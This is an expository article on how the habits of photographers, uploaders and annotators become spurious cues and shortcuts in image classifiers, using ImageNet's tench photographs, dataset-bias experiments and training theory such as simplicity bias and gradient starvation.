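# How photographers' and annotators' habits become features in learned concepts

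## What a learned concept is, and how a habit can enter it

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns the name of a category. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, checked which parts of a photograph led their classifier to return "tench", a freshwater fish. They often found fingers against a greenish background. Anglers like to hold a tench up for the camera, and the classifier had learned from their photographs.

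The same thing can happen wherever a model learns from material that people made for their own purposes. Photographs reflect what someone thought worth photographing and how they framed it, and labels, captions and ratings reflect how someone did a job. Some of these habits become part of the categories the model learns.

### Models and their data

A classifier of this kind learns from example pictures and contains no written description of a fish. Its developers collect the pictures, label each with the answer they want (such as "tench" or "garbage truck"), and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers mostly agree with the labels. These labeled pictures are the training data. The developers then measure accuracy on a test set of pictures they kept out of training. Much of the research on photographs uses ImageNet-1k, a collection of over a million pictures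 in 1,000 categories, sixteen of which are fish.

After 2012, researchers discovered that networks trained on ImageNet were useful for other tasks (Liu and He, 2024, *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*). Such a network can serve as an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers that other systems use instead of the pixels. Similar pictures should get similar numbers, but encoders differ in what they treat as similar. *How many labels do you need?* (2026) compared two encoders on 250 underwater images from five habitats, using a score that runs from -1 to 1 and rises as groups become tighter and better separated. An adapted version of DINOv2 grouped the images much more by whether a fish was present (0.66) than by habitat (0.26). The older ResNet-50 grouped them much more by habitat (0.62) than by whether a fish was present (0.17). A fish detector built on the ResNet-50 numbers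 would have to rely mostly on the seabed and the clarity of the water.

A CLIP-style model, named after OpenAI's CLIP, learns from pictures on the web and the text that appeared beside them. Training adjusts the model until it can match a picture, such as one of a garbage truck, with its caption. Lettering and faces often help with this matching. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) say this is probably why both so strongly affect the numbers CLIP uses to represent an image.

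A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. For example, it can answer yes or no when asked whether a street photograph contains a fire hydrant. A text-to-image model produces a picture from a written request, such as "an angler with a tench". Older image generators accepted only a category name. In 2020, Janelle Shane's blog AI Weirdness published images that one of them, BigGAN, generated for "tench" after training on ImageNet. They showed men with a great many pink fingers holding a green, speckled fish with no clear head or tail.

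### Habit, cue, concept and shortcut

Here, a habit is a recurring social practice of the people who produce data, such as holding a caught fish up to the camera. A cue is any property of an input that raises or lowers a model's confidence in an answer. Both the shape of a fin and the thumb of the angler holding the fish can be cues for "tench". The learned concept is the whole set of cues by which a trained model recognises or produces a category, and it may differ from what people mean by the word. For example, the model's concept of a tench may include parts of the angler, even though people use the word only for the fish, whether it is in a pond or in someone's hands.

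Fingers are a spurious cue, meaning one that occurs with a category in the training data but isn't part of what the category means. A spurious cue may do no visible harm, for instance when it only makes the model slightly more confident in an answer the fins had already determined. It becomes a shortcut when the model relies on it and fails once the data change. Not every accidental pattern in the data becomes a cue. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, allows for a model that exploits only some of these patterns. Counting fingers in a photo collection therefore can't establish whether or how a model uses them, so the model itself has to be tested.

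Not all spurious cues come from habits. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes correlations that exist in the world from those created by how the data was sampled. Waterbirds spend more time on water than landbirds do, so a representative set of photographs would still show that correlation. Tench are rarely in human hands, but people tend to photograph them while someone is holding them. The resulting link between tench and fingers would almost disappear in a representative sample of tench.

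Whether a cue counts as spurious depends on the task. An app that sorts holiday pictures into "fishing trip" and "other" ought to use the hands. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found very few that used the statistician's definition, a correlation without causation. Researchers instead called a correlation spurious because it was irrelevant to the task, didn't carry over to new data, wouldn't be used by a human, or did social harm. A cue can meet one of these criteria without meeting the others. An irrelevant cue might still work everywhere, which would make it spurious in the sense used here but not a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field has no settled formal definition of a shortcut either. The definition above, which requires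 both reliance and failure, stays close to that of Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, who apply the word to rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under harder conditions.

### Whose habits

Photographers decide what deserves a picture, where to stand and when to press the button. Sellers stage their goods; for example, a watch in an advertisement usually shows ten past ten. Uploaders choose which pictures to publish and what to write under them, and search engines pick pictures by those words. The makers of ImageNet took candidates from Google Image Search and had members of the public check them. *Bugs in the Data* (Luccioni and Rolnick, 2022) observes that a wrong name could therefore come from the photographer and get past a checker who didn't know the right one.

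Other workers supply text and judgements. Caption writers mention some things in a picture and leave out others, which contributes to reporting bias, the gap between how often things occur and how often people mention them. Annotators, who label examples or write new ones as instructed, fall into routines that can leave annotation artifacts, patterns that make it possible to guess the label without solving the task. Raters read two answers from a model and mark the one they prefer. Developers train models on these records, known as preference data, which also reflect the raters' tastes.

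Most of this work leaves few traces in the finished dataset. Dataset archaeology means reconstructing who made a dataset, how, and under what instructions, to explain its contents.

### From a practice to an error

A habit enters a learned concept in four steps. ImageNet's fish categories are a good example because different researchers have measured different parts of the process. In the first step, anglers photograph their catch.

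The practice then leaves a pattern in the data. Luccioni and Rolnick had experts review the 13,450 wild-animal pictures in ImageNet-1k's validation set, which researchers use for testing. People appeared in 61.6% of the pictures in five fish categories (tench, barracouta, coho salmon, sturgeon and gar), compared with 24.6% across all sixteen fish categories.

By these counts, knowing that a randomly chosen fish picture includes a person raises the chance that it belongs to one of the five trophy categories from 31% to about 78%. The sixteen categories have 50 pictures each, 800 in all, and about 197 of them include people. The five trophy categories supply 250 of the 800 pictures and about 154 of the 197 with people. *UNMASK* calls this kind of association a data artifact, meaning an attribute *a* and a label *y* for which P(*y* | *a*) differs from P(*y*).

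Next, a model learns to use the regularity as a cue. Kauffmann and colleagues examined three image encoders trained without category labels, CLIP, SimCLR and BarlowTwins. They traced the similarity between two pictures back to the pixels responsible. For pairs of fish photographs, those pixels lay on the human. CLIP relied on the face, SimCLR and BarlowTwins relied on the body, and none of the three responded much to the fish.

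The same researchers also tested what happens when the regularity no longer holds. They trained a simple classifier on top of each encoder to tell the sixteen fish apart. They then kept only the test pictures with people in them and reweighted the categories so that a person's presence no longer helped identify the fish. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6% with BarlowTwins and from 82.2% to 78.6% with SimCLR. More than 70% of the errors put the fish into one of the six categories where people were most common, the five above plus stingray.

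A network trained on ImageNet's labels in the ordinary way dropped less, from 86.2% to 84.2%, and 55.4% of its errors fell into those six categories. It dropped further, to 81.9%, on fish pictures without people. These figures don't show whether the network had made some use of the people or whether those pictures are simply harder (many fish photographs in ImageNet are badly blurred).

A model that relies on a cue can miss an object when the cue is absent, and report an object that isn't there when the cue is present. *SpurLens* (Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language models for both errors, using pictures that contained the object, the cue, both or neither. In one example, the object was a fire hydrant and the cue was a street. Llama-3.2 recognised 96% of hydrants in street scenes and 83% in unusual places such as a warehouse. It also reported a hydrant seven times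 as often in pictures of streets without one as in random hydrant-free pictures. The paper found large gaps of this sort in all five models it tested.

### Why the usual test misses it

Developers normally get a test set by collecting one pool of examples and splitting it at random. This helps catch a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that has learned a shortcut, because the same habit appears in both the training and test sets. If anglers hold the fish in most of the training pictures of tench, they also hold it in most of the test pictures, so a classifier that identifies tench by the fingers will score well. Luccioni and Rolnick found their 61.6% in the pictures researchers use to grade ImageNet classifiers.

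In a toy version of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this task, because the network could go by shape, by the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or by position. All three give right answers on new pictures made in the same way, so you can't tell from the test score which one the network has learned. When the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, accuracy fell to the level of guessing, because the network had learned position.

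Language tasks have the same weakness. According to *GridVQA-X* (2026), models that answer questions about pictures often rely only on the question's wording, which works as long as the test questions come from the same distribution as the training questions. One simple check is to withhold the part of the input that ought to matter. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, tried to predict the labels from metadata alone. When labels can be predicted without the relevant input, the benchmark needs scrutiny before anyone credits a model for its score.

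The obvious remedy is to test on somebody else's data. *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) did this with six photo collections. Car classifiers scored an average of 53.4% on the collection they were trained on and 27.5% on the other five. Photographic habits can't explain all of that drop, because the collections also differed in which scenes were common, how labellers used words, and what was included as examples of "not a car".

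Each collection does seem to be recognizable from its pictures. Liu and He trained a network to identify which of three large web collections a picture came from, and it was right 84.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. But this accuracy is not a reliable measure of how differently the three portray the world, because Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, showed that much of the signal is image size. The collections hold pictures of different original resolutions, and shrinking them to a common format leaves faint traces that a network can detect. When they grouped the pictures by content instead, using DINOv2, the collections became almost impossible to tell apart. They concede that DINOv2 may miss some real differences, but the gap between the two results is too wide for that alone to explain it.

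Comparing collections can expose only the habits that differ between them, and Torralba and Efros already suspected that photographers might take pictures in much the same way everywhere. If the tench photos in every collection come from anglers, a classifier that recognizes tench by the fingers holding the fish will do well on all of them. To catch the problem, someone has to find pictures of tench taken by people with other habits, such as divers.

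## How image datasets are assembled and what each step selects

The photographs in ImageNet already existed online. Image search engines returned candidates for each noun on a chosen list, and paid online workers picked out the ones that matched. Each step filters out some pictures, but no step filters out a photo of a tench (a freshwater fish) just because an angler is holding it.

### Choosing the nouns

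*ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) took its nouns from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that a husky is a kind of working dog and a working dog is a kind of dog. WordNet has about 80,000 groups of nouns, and *ImageNet* aimed to collect an average of 500 to 1,000 pictures for most of them.

ImageNet-1k began as the category list for an annual competition. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the organisers drew the first list at random and then removed obscure categories by hand. In 2011 the competition began requiring programs to draw a box around the object, so the organisers dropped categories like "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 categories with dog breeds to test finer distinctions. The list has had 120 breeds ever since, nearly one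 category in eight.

Most of the wild animals on the list are familiar to Americans and Europeans. Luccioni and Rolnick counted 93 categories of mammals and 27 of insects, although about six thousand species of mammals and a million of insects are known. Of some sixty species of eagle, the list has only the bald eagle, the national bird of the United States. A classifier can only return names on its list, so it mislabels every other species of eagle.

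The full ImageNet, with more than 21,000 categories, also included nouns for people, many of which don't imply a particular appearance. Most of the pictures under "wrongdoer, offender" were mugshots from US state and county websites, because these sites publish pictures of offenders. *The Nine Lives of ImageNet* (Luccioni and Crawford, 2024) recounts that the dataset was updated after critics found the people categories highly problematic. One criterion for the update was "imageability", or how easily a picture can show what a word means. ImageNet's makers expected only 139 of the 2,832 people categories to remain after the update.

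### Searching the web

Deng and colleagues sent each group of synonyms to several search engines. Each engine returned only a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they added words from higher up the hierarchy ("whippet dog", "whippet greyhound") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian. They collected an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per category. They estimated that about 10% of web image search results were correct. *Image recognition from raw labels collected without annotators* (2019) describes a similar search for 100 ImageNet categories on Flickr, the photo-sharing site that supplied many of ImageNet's pictures. Between 10% and 50% of those results were correct, depending on the category and the search words.

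The search also supplies each picture's label, which is the WordNet entry behind the query that found it, as *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) explains. No one looks at a picture and asks what it shows. A photograph can be labeled "tench" only if someone thought the fish worth photographing, put the picture online with the right word near it, and got it ranked high enough for the search engine to return it, all of which anglers routinely do.

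Search results also favour whatever people post most. The black-footed ferret is rare, nocturnal and endangered, while pet ferrets are common. Luccioni and Rolnick found at most two black-footed ferrets among the 50 pictures in that category, and nearly all the others showed pet ferrets inside houses. The category "goldfinch" refers to a species of Europe, Africa and Asia, but 90% of its pictures were wrong, and most of those showed the American goldfinch. Categories with correct labels can be skewed in the same way. Every picture under "jay" shows a jay, but 62% show the North American blue jay, one of 49 jay species worldwide. Luccioni and Rolnick attribute these patterns to web search, which covers some regions much better than others, especially in English. They inferred this from the finished dataset, since they had no record of the original search results, but it's hard to think of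 another reason for so many pet ferrets.

The search ranking may itself contain earlier workers' judgements. The researchers who repeated the search on Flickr avoided Google for this reason, because its image search by then relied on machine learning from examples that people had labelled.

### Checking at a glance

Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, checked the candidate pictures for ImageNet. Between July 2008 and April 2010, about 49,000 workers from 167 countries went through more than 160 million pictures. Fei-Fei Li, who led the project, estimated that a person could judge at most two pictures a second. The original plan was to check 400 million pictures three times each, which at that speed would have taken one person 19 years of nonstop work.

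Each worker saw a definition, a link to Wikipedia and a grid of small pictures, and clicked on the ones that contained the object. The instructions said to ignore clutter and accept partly hidden objects, because the dataset's makers wanted variety. A worker who followed them would remove a photo of a carp from the tench category but keep one of a man holding a tench. The check was meant to correct the labels, and it did not filter out photographers' habits.

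Workers often disagreed, so Deng and colleagues collected votes on each picture until they were confident enough in the answer. The number of votes needed depended on the category. A single "yes" made it 85% likely that a picture showed a cat, but only 69% likely that it showed a Burmese cat. With three "yes" votes and no dissent, the figures rose to 99% and 90%. The team worked out these probabilities from a sample of pictures in each category, with at least ten people voting on each picture.

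Voting removes mistakes that workers make independently, but not mistakes they all share. If every worker labels a pet ferret as a black-footed ferret, more votes only increase confidence in the wrong label.

The working conditions made shared mistakes more likely. Workers earned a few cents per task, couldn't see each other's answers, and lost the payment if the requester rejected their work. They had good reason to go with whatever most of the grid seemed to show. In the full ImageNet, "Parisian" was defined as a native or resident of Paris, but a large share of the pictures showed Paris Hilton. "Reformer" was defined as equipment for refining fuel. Although workers had to confirm that definition before they could start, they filled the category with Pilates machines and people exercising on them.

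Luccioni and Rolnick had 20 experts check the labels on 13,450 pictures of wild animals. The experts, all with at least graduate-level training in the animals they judged, found 12.3% of the labels wrong, with the lowest rate for birds (7%) and the highest for reptiles (27%). In 16 of the 269 categories, at least half the pictures were mislabeled. The kit fox is a species, but "kit" is also the word for any young fox, and 92% of the pictures labeled "kit fox" showed the young of other species. About half of the pictures labeled "leaf beetle" were also wrong, and most of those showed other beetles sitting on leaves.

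These error rates are much higher than those the dataset's makers reported. Deng and colleagues found that 99.7% of labels were right in a sample of 80 mammal and vehicle categories, and Russakovsky and colleagues found only 5 errors in 1,500 test pictures. Wild animals make up 27% of ImageNet-1k. If 12.3% of those labels are wrong, a random sample of 1,500 pictures should contain about 50 mislabelled animals, not counting errors in other categories.

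The most likely explanation is that the earlier checks also relied on people who weren't wildlife experts. A second layperson will accept a pet ferret for the same reason the first one did, so the 99.7% probably measures how well laypeople agree. The expert review has weaknesses too (one person judged a whole set of the bird categories), but it counted ties in favour of the existing label, which would make 12.3% an underestimate if anything. The review cost nearly $10,000. At the same price per picture, reviewing ImageNet-1k's 1.28 million training pictures would cost nearly $1 million.

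How readily workers accept a picture, and how many of them must agree, also affect which pictures get in. A fish in clear side view will win nearly every vote, while one seen head-on through murky water may win only half. A collection that requires near-unanimity will therefore hold a larger share of typical views than one that accepts a bare majority, even if both use the same search terms. This makes ImageNet hard to reproduce. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new validation set following the original protocol. Liu and He report that models were less accurate on the new pictures than on the old ones. One possible cause is a difference in how readily workers accepted pictures.

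### Collecting without checkers

Later collections were too big for this kind of checking. The version of LAION that Liu and He studied has two billion pairs of pictures and text from Common Crawl, an organisation that copies web pages in bulk. The text is alt-text, which a web page's author can attach to a picture for people who can't see it. LAION has no list of nouns, and instead of paid checkers, a program uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches its text and throws out the pairs that score too low.

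Filtering with CLIP instead of human workers changes whose habits enter the dataset. Several workers had to approve each ImageNet picture as a match for a noun, while LAION kept pictures whose accompanying text CLIP scored as a good match. CLIP responds strongly to lettering, so pictures with their own description printed on them, such as many advertisements, book covers and posters, are more likely to pass.

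*Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets* (Zeng, Yin and Liu, 2024) compares three collections used to train image models. YFCC holds 100 million pictures that users uploaded to Flickr, with little filtering. CC holds 12 million pairs of pictures and text from across the web. DataComp holds a billion such pairs from Common Crawl and, like LAION, used CLIP as a filter. Its makers also favoured pictures that resembled those in ImageNet, which tend to centre on a single object. Zeng and colleagues suspect this is why DataComp's pictures contain the fewest different objects on average. If they are right, the choices of the Mechanical Turk workers who checked ImageNet's pictures around 2009 still influence DataComp, even though no such workers checked its pictures.

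### Reconstructing how a collection was made

A photograph on Flickr comes with a name, an album, tags and comments, which may show who took it and why. ImageNet's makers kept the picture and replaced the rest with a WordNet entry. They told workers to accept only photographs, not paintings or drawings, and then used the photographs as if they were direct views of the objects. Because the information about the photographer was dropped, a researcher who wants to know why hands appear in pictures of tench, a fish, must find out separately who photographs them.

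Dataset archaeology has to work from papers, instructions, search terms and the pictures themselves. Luccioni and Rolnick use the word "archaeology" for earlier work that exposed racist and misogynist assumptions in ImageNet and other datasets. In *Bringing the People Back In*, Denton, Hanna and colleagues (2020) proposed a similar programme called "genealogy". They wanted to know how and why people had created a dataset, and whose values had guided what they collected, because critics had mostly examined only the contents.

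*On the genealogy of machine learning datasets* (2021) applies the method to the main texts about ImageNet's creation and impact. It identifies three themes behind ImageNet and other large image collections: the accumulation of ever more data, the idea that meaning can be constructed by computation, and the invisibility of some of the labour. Because of that invisibility, anyone studying habits may not know how fast the workers went or what they were asked to ignore, which makes it hard to understand how a category could fill up with Pilates machines.

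This method can explain how a habit could have got into a collection, but someone has to examine the pictures to find out whether it did.

### Telling collections apart

One way to check whether image collections differ systematically is to train a model to identify which collection a picture came from. If the collections were fair samples of the same visual world, the model would do no better than chance. Torralba and Efros introduced this test in 2011 as a game called "Name That Dataset". With twelve collections, guessing would be right one time in twelve, and a simple classifier did much better. According to *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015), one of the causes they named is that collectors use different devices and prefer different viewpoints and lighting.

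Liu and He's results suggest that making image collections much larger has not made them differ less, as many researchers had hoped it would. Their network identified which of three large collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp, an image came from with 84.7% accuracy. They also tested all twenty combinations of three collections from a set of six, which added LAION, ImageNet and a collection from Wikipedia. Accuracy ranged from 62.8% to 92.7%, and was below 80% only for the four combinations that contained both DataComp and LAION, which share a source, Common Crawl, and a filter, CLIP. With all six collections at once, the network was right 69.2% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

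As a control, Liu and He drew three random samples from YFCC and trained a network to tell them apart. As expected, it did no better than chance on new pictures. They also gave the original three-way task to 20 machine learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples without a time limit. The researchers averaged 45.4% accuracy, while a network with only 7,000 parameters, tiny by modern standards, reached 72.4%.

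So small a network probably doesn't understand the content of photographs better than people do. Saleknia and Sabokrou traced much of the signal to image size, and tested this with computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. When the textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, three networks assigned 75% to 83% of them to DataComp. At 640 by 640 pixels, a typical size in CC, the networks assigned about half to CC. Shrinking real photographs to a very small size and enlarging them again, which blurs traces of their original size, cut accuracy from around 85% to around 70%. DataComp and LAION also have similar image sizes, which may be part of the reason they are hard to tell apart.

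Zeng and colleagues removed most of the information from the pictures, one kind at a time, and trained a new network on what was left. Their network was right 82.0% of the time on the original pictures, after a shorter training run than Liu and He's.

| What the network received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original picture | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
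| Map showing the type of object at each point | 69.8% |
| One-sentence description written by a model | 63.8% |
| Named boxes around objects | 61.9% |
| All pixels in random order | 52.2% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Guessing | 33.3% |

The descriptions matter most for the dispute about image size because a network that reads only sentences, such as "a food truck is parked on the side of the road", can hardly be using traces of resizing. It still identified the correct collection nearly twice as often as guessing would. Saleknia and Sabokrou's grouping by content matched the collections only 47% of the time, but that method doesn't use collection labels, so it can miss a real difference in content if the pictures vary more in other ways. Together, the experiments suggest that the collections do differ in what they show.

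Both teams also describe similar differences between the datasets. YFCC has more outdoor scenes, streets and people doing things together, while CC and DataComp have more household goods, products and graphics. Saleknia and Sabokrou found that CC leans towards people, clothes and interiors, and DataComp towards objects photographed as if for a catalogue. YFCC's pictures are also much darker on average, so average colour alone identified about 80% of them. Zeng and colleagues attribute the differences to the images' sources, since people use Flickr for personal photos, landscapes and social occasions, while web pages carry a lot of professional material such as advertisements.

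The features that identify an image's source dataset depend on the kind of image. For chest X-rays, *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that networks could again identify the source with high accuracy, but they relied mainly on brightness and texture and hardly at all on anatomy.

Models trained on a collection can also reproduce its distinguishing features. Zeng and colleagues trained a separate image generator on each of the three collections and used it to produce new pictures without text prompts. Another network correctly identified which generator had made a picture 77.6% of the time, almost as often as it identified which collection an original photograph came from.

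## Why training turns a habit into a cue

Training reduces a model's prediction error without restricting which parts of a picture the model can use to predict a label. Anything that helps predict "tench" can therefore become a cue for it, including the angler holding the fish.

### What lowers the error

A classifier usually gives each category a probability. Its error on one picture, called the loss, is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the correct label. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is 0.15 bits when *p* is 90% and 6.6 bits when *p* is 1%. Training lowers the average loss over all the pictures.

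*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) splits this average into two parts. One is the uncertainty that would remain even if the model gave every label its true probability for every picture. The other is a penalty that grows as the model's probabilities move away from the true ones. The true probabilities here are those of the dataset, so they reflect the habits of the people who made it. If most tench in the data are in someone's hands, a model that ignores the hands incurs a penalty on pictures where the fish alone leaves some doubt about the label.

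The weight of a single cue as evidence is its log-likelihood ratio:

log [ P(cue | class) / P(cue | other classes) ]

A cue's likelihood ratio is how common the cue is in one class divided by how common it is in another. Adding the logarithm of this ratio to the logarithm of the odds before seeing the cue gives the logarithm of the odds afterwards. If a cue is equally common in all classes, its ratio is 1 and the logarithm is zero, so seeing it doesn't change the odds.

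Luccioni and Rolnick found people in 61.6% of the 250 pictures of the five trophy fish and in 6.7% of all 13,450 wildlife pictures. The worked example in the table uses approximate counts calculated from these rounded percentages, so its results are illustrative.

| | Five trophy fish | All other wild animals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in picture | 154 | 747 | 901 |
| No person | 96 | 12,453 | 12,549 |
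| Total | 250 | 13,200 | 13,450 |

The chance that a random picture shows one of the five fish is 250 in 13,450, or about 1.9%. If the picture includes a person, the chance rises to 154 in 901, or about 17%. If it doesn't, the chance falls to about 0.8%. People appear in 61.6% of the fish pictures (154 of 250) and 5.7% of the others (747 of 13,200), so the likelihood ratio is about 11, or 3.4 bits. A model could use the presence or absence of a person alone to cut its average loss on the question "is this one of the five?" by about a fifth.

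The same counts show that a person in the picture doesn't help tell a tench from a coho salmon, and that 96 of the 250 pictures have no person at all. A network trained on the labels needs other features for those cases. This may partly explain why the ImageNet-trained network that Kauffmann and colleagues tested lost only two points when people stopped being informative. But the angler may be the best evidence left in a badly blurred photo, and the experts found severe blur in 10.8% of the fish pictures, compared with 2.2% of all the wildlife pictures.

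A dataset can contain many sets of cues that are each good enough for the task. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues used trained networks to pick out the most useful 5% of pixels in each picture of CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. The networks classified these scattered pixels as accurately as whole pictures. New networks trained only on the selected pixels (10% of each picture for ImageNet) lost little accuracy on test pictures reduced in the same way. A trained network chose the pixels, so their positions may have revealed some of its answer. But a second network of the same design was only 25.8% accurate on pixels that the first classified with 94.8% accuracy, so the two had evidently learned the same task from different cues.

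### Predictive cues and available cues

The likelihood ratio measures only how well a cue predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call this predictivity and distinguish it from availability, which is how easily a model can extract the cue from its input. They studied whether a model can come to rely on an available cue over a more predictive one.

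Researchers generated artificial data in which two features predicted the answer, and mixed both into lists of 100 numbers. The core feature was right 90% of the time. They multiplied the other feature, the potential shortcut, by a larger factor so that it made up more of the input. They then compared each network's decisions with those of the statistically best classifier for the same data. When the two features were equally predictive, the networks relied more on the amplified one. With enough amplification, they relied more on it even when it was less predictive. This bias was stronger in deeper networks.

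The team repeated the test with pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. ResNet-18, a standard image network, relied more on the larger shape, again even when that shape's colour was the worse guide. An angler often fills more of the frame than the fish does, so by this account the angler should be the more available cue, although the experiment didn't test this.

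Photographs gave a similar result. In Waterbirds, a dataset for telling waterbirds from landbirds, the researchers kept the bird 99% predictive of the label and varied how well the background predicted it. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on pictures where bird and background disagreed fell much further than an optimal classifier's would. It recovered somewhat when the researchers enlarged the bird, removed patches of background or took away the background's colour. These changes made the background harder to use without changing how well it predicted the label, which is good evidence that availability matters separately from predictiveness.

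Hermann and colleagues also proved, for a simplified model of a very wide network with one hidden layer, that the network treats two equally predictive features unequally whenever one is more available. The bias disappears if the network is purely linear. The proof relies on several approximations, and the difference between the features appears only in the ninth derivative of the paper's measure of sensitivity, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size.

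In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) found the same pattern in standard test datasets such as Waterbirds and CelebA, a collection of celebrity face photographs. The shortcut features they measured were less predictive than the intended ones but more available.

### Simplicity and the amount of data

Simplicity is one thing that makes a cue available. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) defines a feature as simple if a single straight cut separates the classes, and as more complex the more pieces the classifier's boundary needs.

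In one experiment, researchers stacked a picture of a handwritten zero or one on top of a picture of a car or truck. Zeros always came with cars and ones with trucks, so a network could use either half to classify the image. All four image networks tested used only the digit. Randomly swapping the vehicles had no effect on their answers, while swapping the digits reduced their accuracy to chance. The vehicles were learnable, since one of the networks reached 95.4% accuracy on them when it had no digits to use.

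Networks can rely on a simple cue even when a more complex one predicts the labels better. In another of the researchers' datasets, the simple feature could predict 95% of the labels and each complex feature could predict all of them. The networks relied on the simple feature and scored about 95%, although they reached 100% once the researchers removed it. These were small networks on artificial data, so the result shows only that the preference can be this extreme.

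Marty and colleagues explain the preference as a matter of cost. They treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest description of its training labels. The total length is

*L* + *N* × *D*

where *L* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D* is the average penalty per example for imperfect predictions. A model of the habit has a small *L* and a larger *D*. A model of the object costs more to describe but predicts better, so it wins once *N* is large enough. If it needed 20,000 extra bits and saved 0.05 bits per picture (invented numbers), the switch would come at 400,000 pictures.

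One test of this used coloured handwritten digits, where colour was an easy but unreliable guide to the label. Networks trained on few examples relied on colour, while those trained on more relied on shape. Across many versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, however, and used both features for a while.

More data did not always help. In a second set-up, each source of pictures had its own collection of small watermarks, which took a lot of memorising but predicted the label better than the digit did. The networks relied on the digits when they had a moderate amount of data, but on the watermarks when they had a lot. A larger dataset may therefore stop a model from relying on a crude cue but lead it to rely on a subtler one.

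The training method also affects which features a network learns. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) compares stochastic gradient descent, the classic method of adjusting a network after each small batch of examples, with Muon, a newer method that learns different features at a more even pace. The networks were trained on handwritten digits with an added pixel that gave away the answer. Stochastic gradient descent learned the digits better when the pixel was faint, because the digit was then the dominant feature, but Muon did better when the pixel was bright.

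### Why the gradients fade

An easy cue can also hinder the learning of other cues. During training, each example pushes the network's numbers towards a better answer, a push called the gradient. For the loss described above, the push on the correct label's score is proportional to 1 − *p*. An example that the network gets right with 50% confidence therefore pushes that score fifty times harder than one it gets right with 99% confidence. If the angler alone makes the network 99% confident in the correct label, the picture contributes very little to learning about fins, even if they are in plain view.

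*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the name "gradient starvation" for this effect. A later paper, *Gradient Starvation* (2020), demonstrates it with two crescents of points that a network had to separate. When no straight line could divide them, the network learned a curved boundary that used both the horizontal and the vertical position. After the researchers shifted the points just enough for a straight line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal position and drew its boundary very close to the points. Longer training, a different optimiser and several standard remedies made no difference. A penalty on large output scores restored the curved boundary by keeping the network from becoming so confident.

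Two theorems from 2026 describe when the spurious cue gets its head start. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), a network at first learns the spurious feature faster if

β<sub>s</sub>(2α − 1) > β<sub>c</sub>

Here β<sub>s</sub> and β<sub>c</sub> are the strengths of the spurious and core features in the input, and α is the share of examples in which the spurious feature agrees with the label. The spurious feature needs to be only about 11% stronger than the core feature if it agrees with the label 95% of the time, but twice as strong if it agrees 75% of the time.

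LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, follow the process to the end of training. Each of their examples is a long list of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two numbers differ, so neither predicts it alone, while the third number usually equals the label. They prove that a network with one hidden layer learns the third number first and exponentially fast. The examples it fits this way then contribute little to further training, and the true rule stays suppressed. Even with enough data to learn the true rule if there were no shortcut, the network approaches 100% accuracy on examples where the third number matches the label and 0% on those where it doesn't.

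This proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the lists get longer. When LaBonte and Muthukumar kept that share fixed, they found preliminary evidence that the network eventually also learns the true rule, without forgetting the spurious one. The trophy fish pictures are closer to this second case, because 38% of them show no person.

Fading gradients can't be the whole explanation. Lim and colleagues showed that a shortcut can still dominate when training limits the network's confidence, as the penalty on large scores does. In their simplest case, a linear network learns from several groups of examples that point in unrelated directions. The weight it finally gives to a group's direction has the size

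*w* = π*m* / (*v* + π*m*²)

where π is the group's share of the data, *m* is the distance of its average from zero, and *v* is the average spread within groups. Take *m* = 1 and *v* = 0.5. A group with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64, and one with 10% gets 0.17. If the examples within each group were identical (*v* = 0), both weights would be 1. So the majority habit keeps its advantage after training has finished, as long as the pictures vary, and photographs always do.

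### Labels, captions, crops and generated pictures

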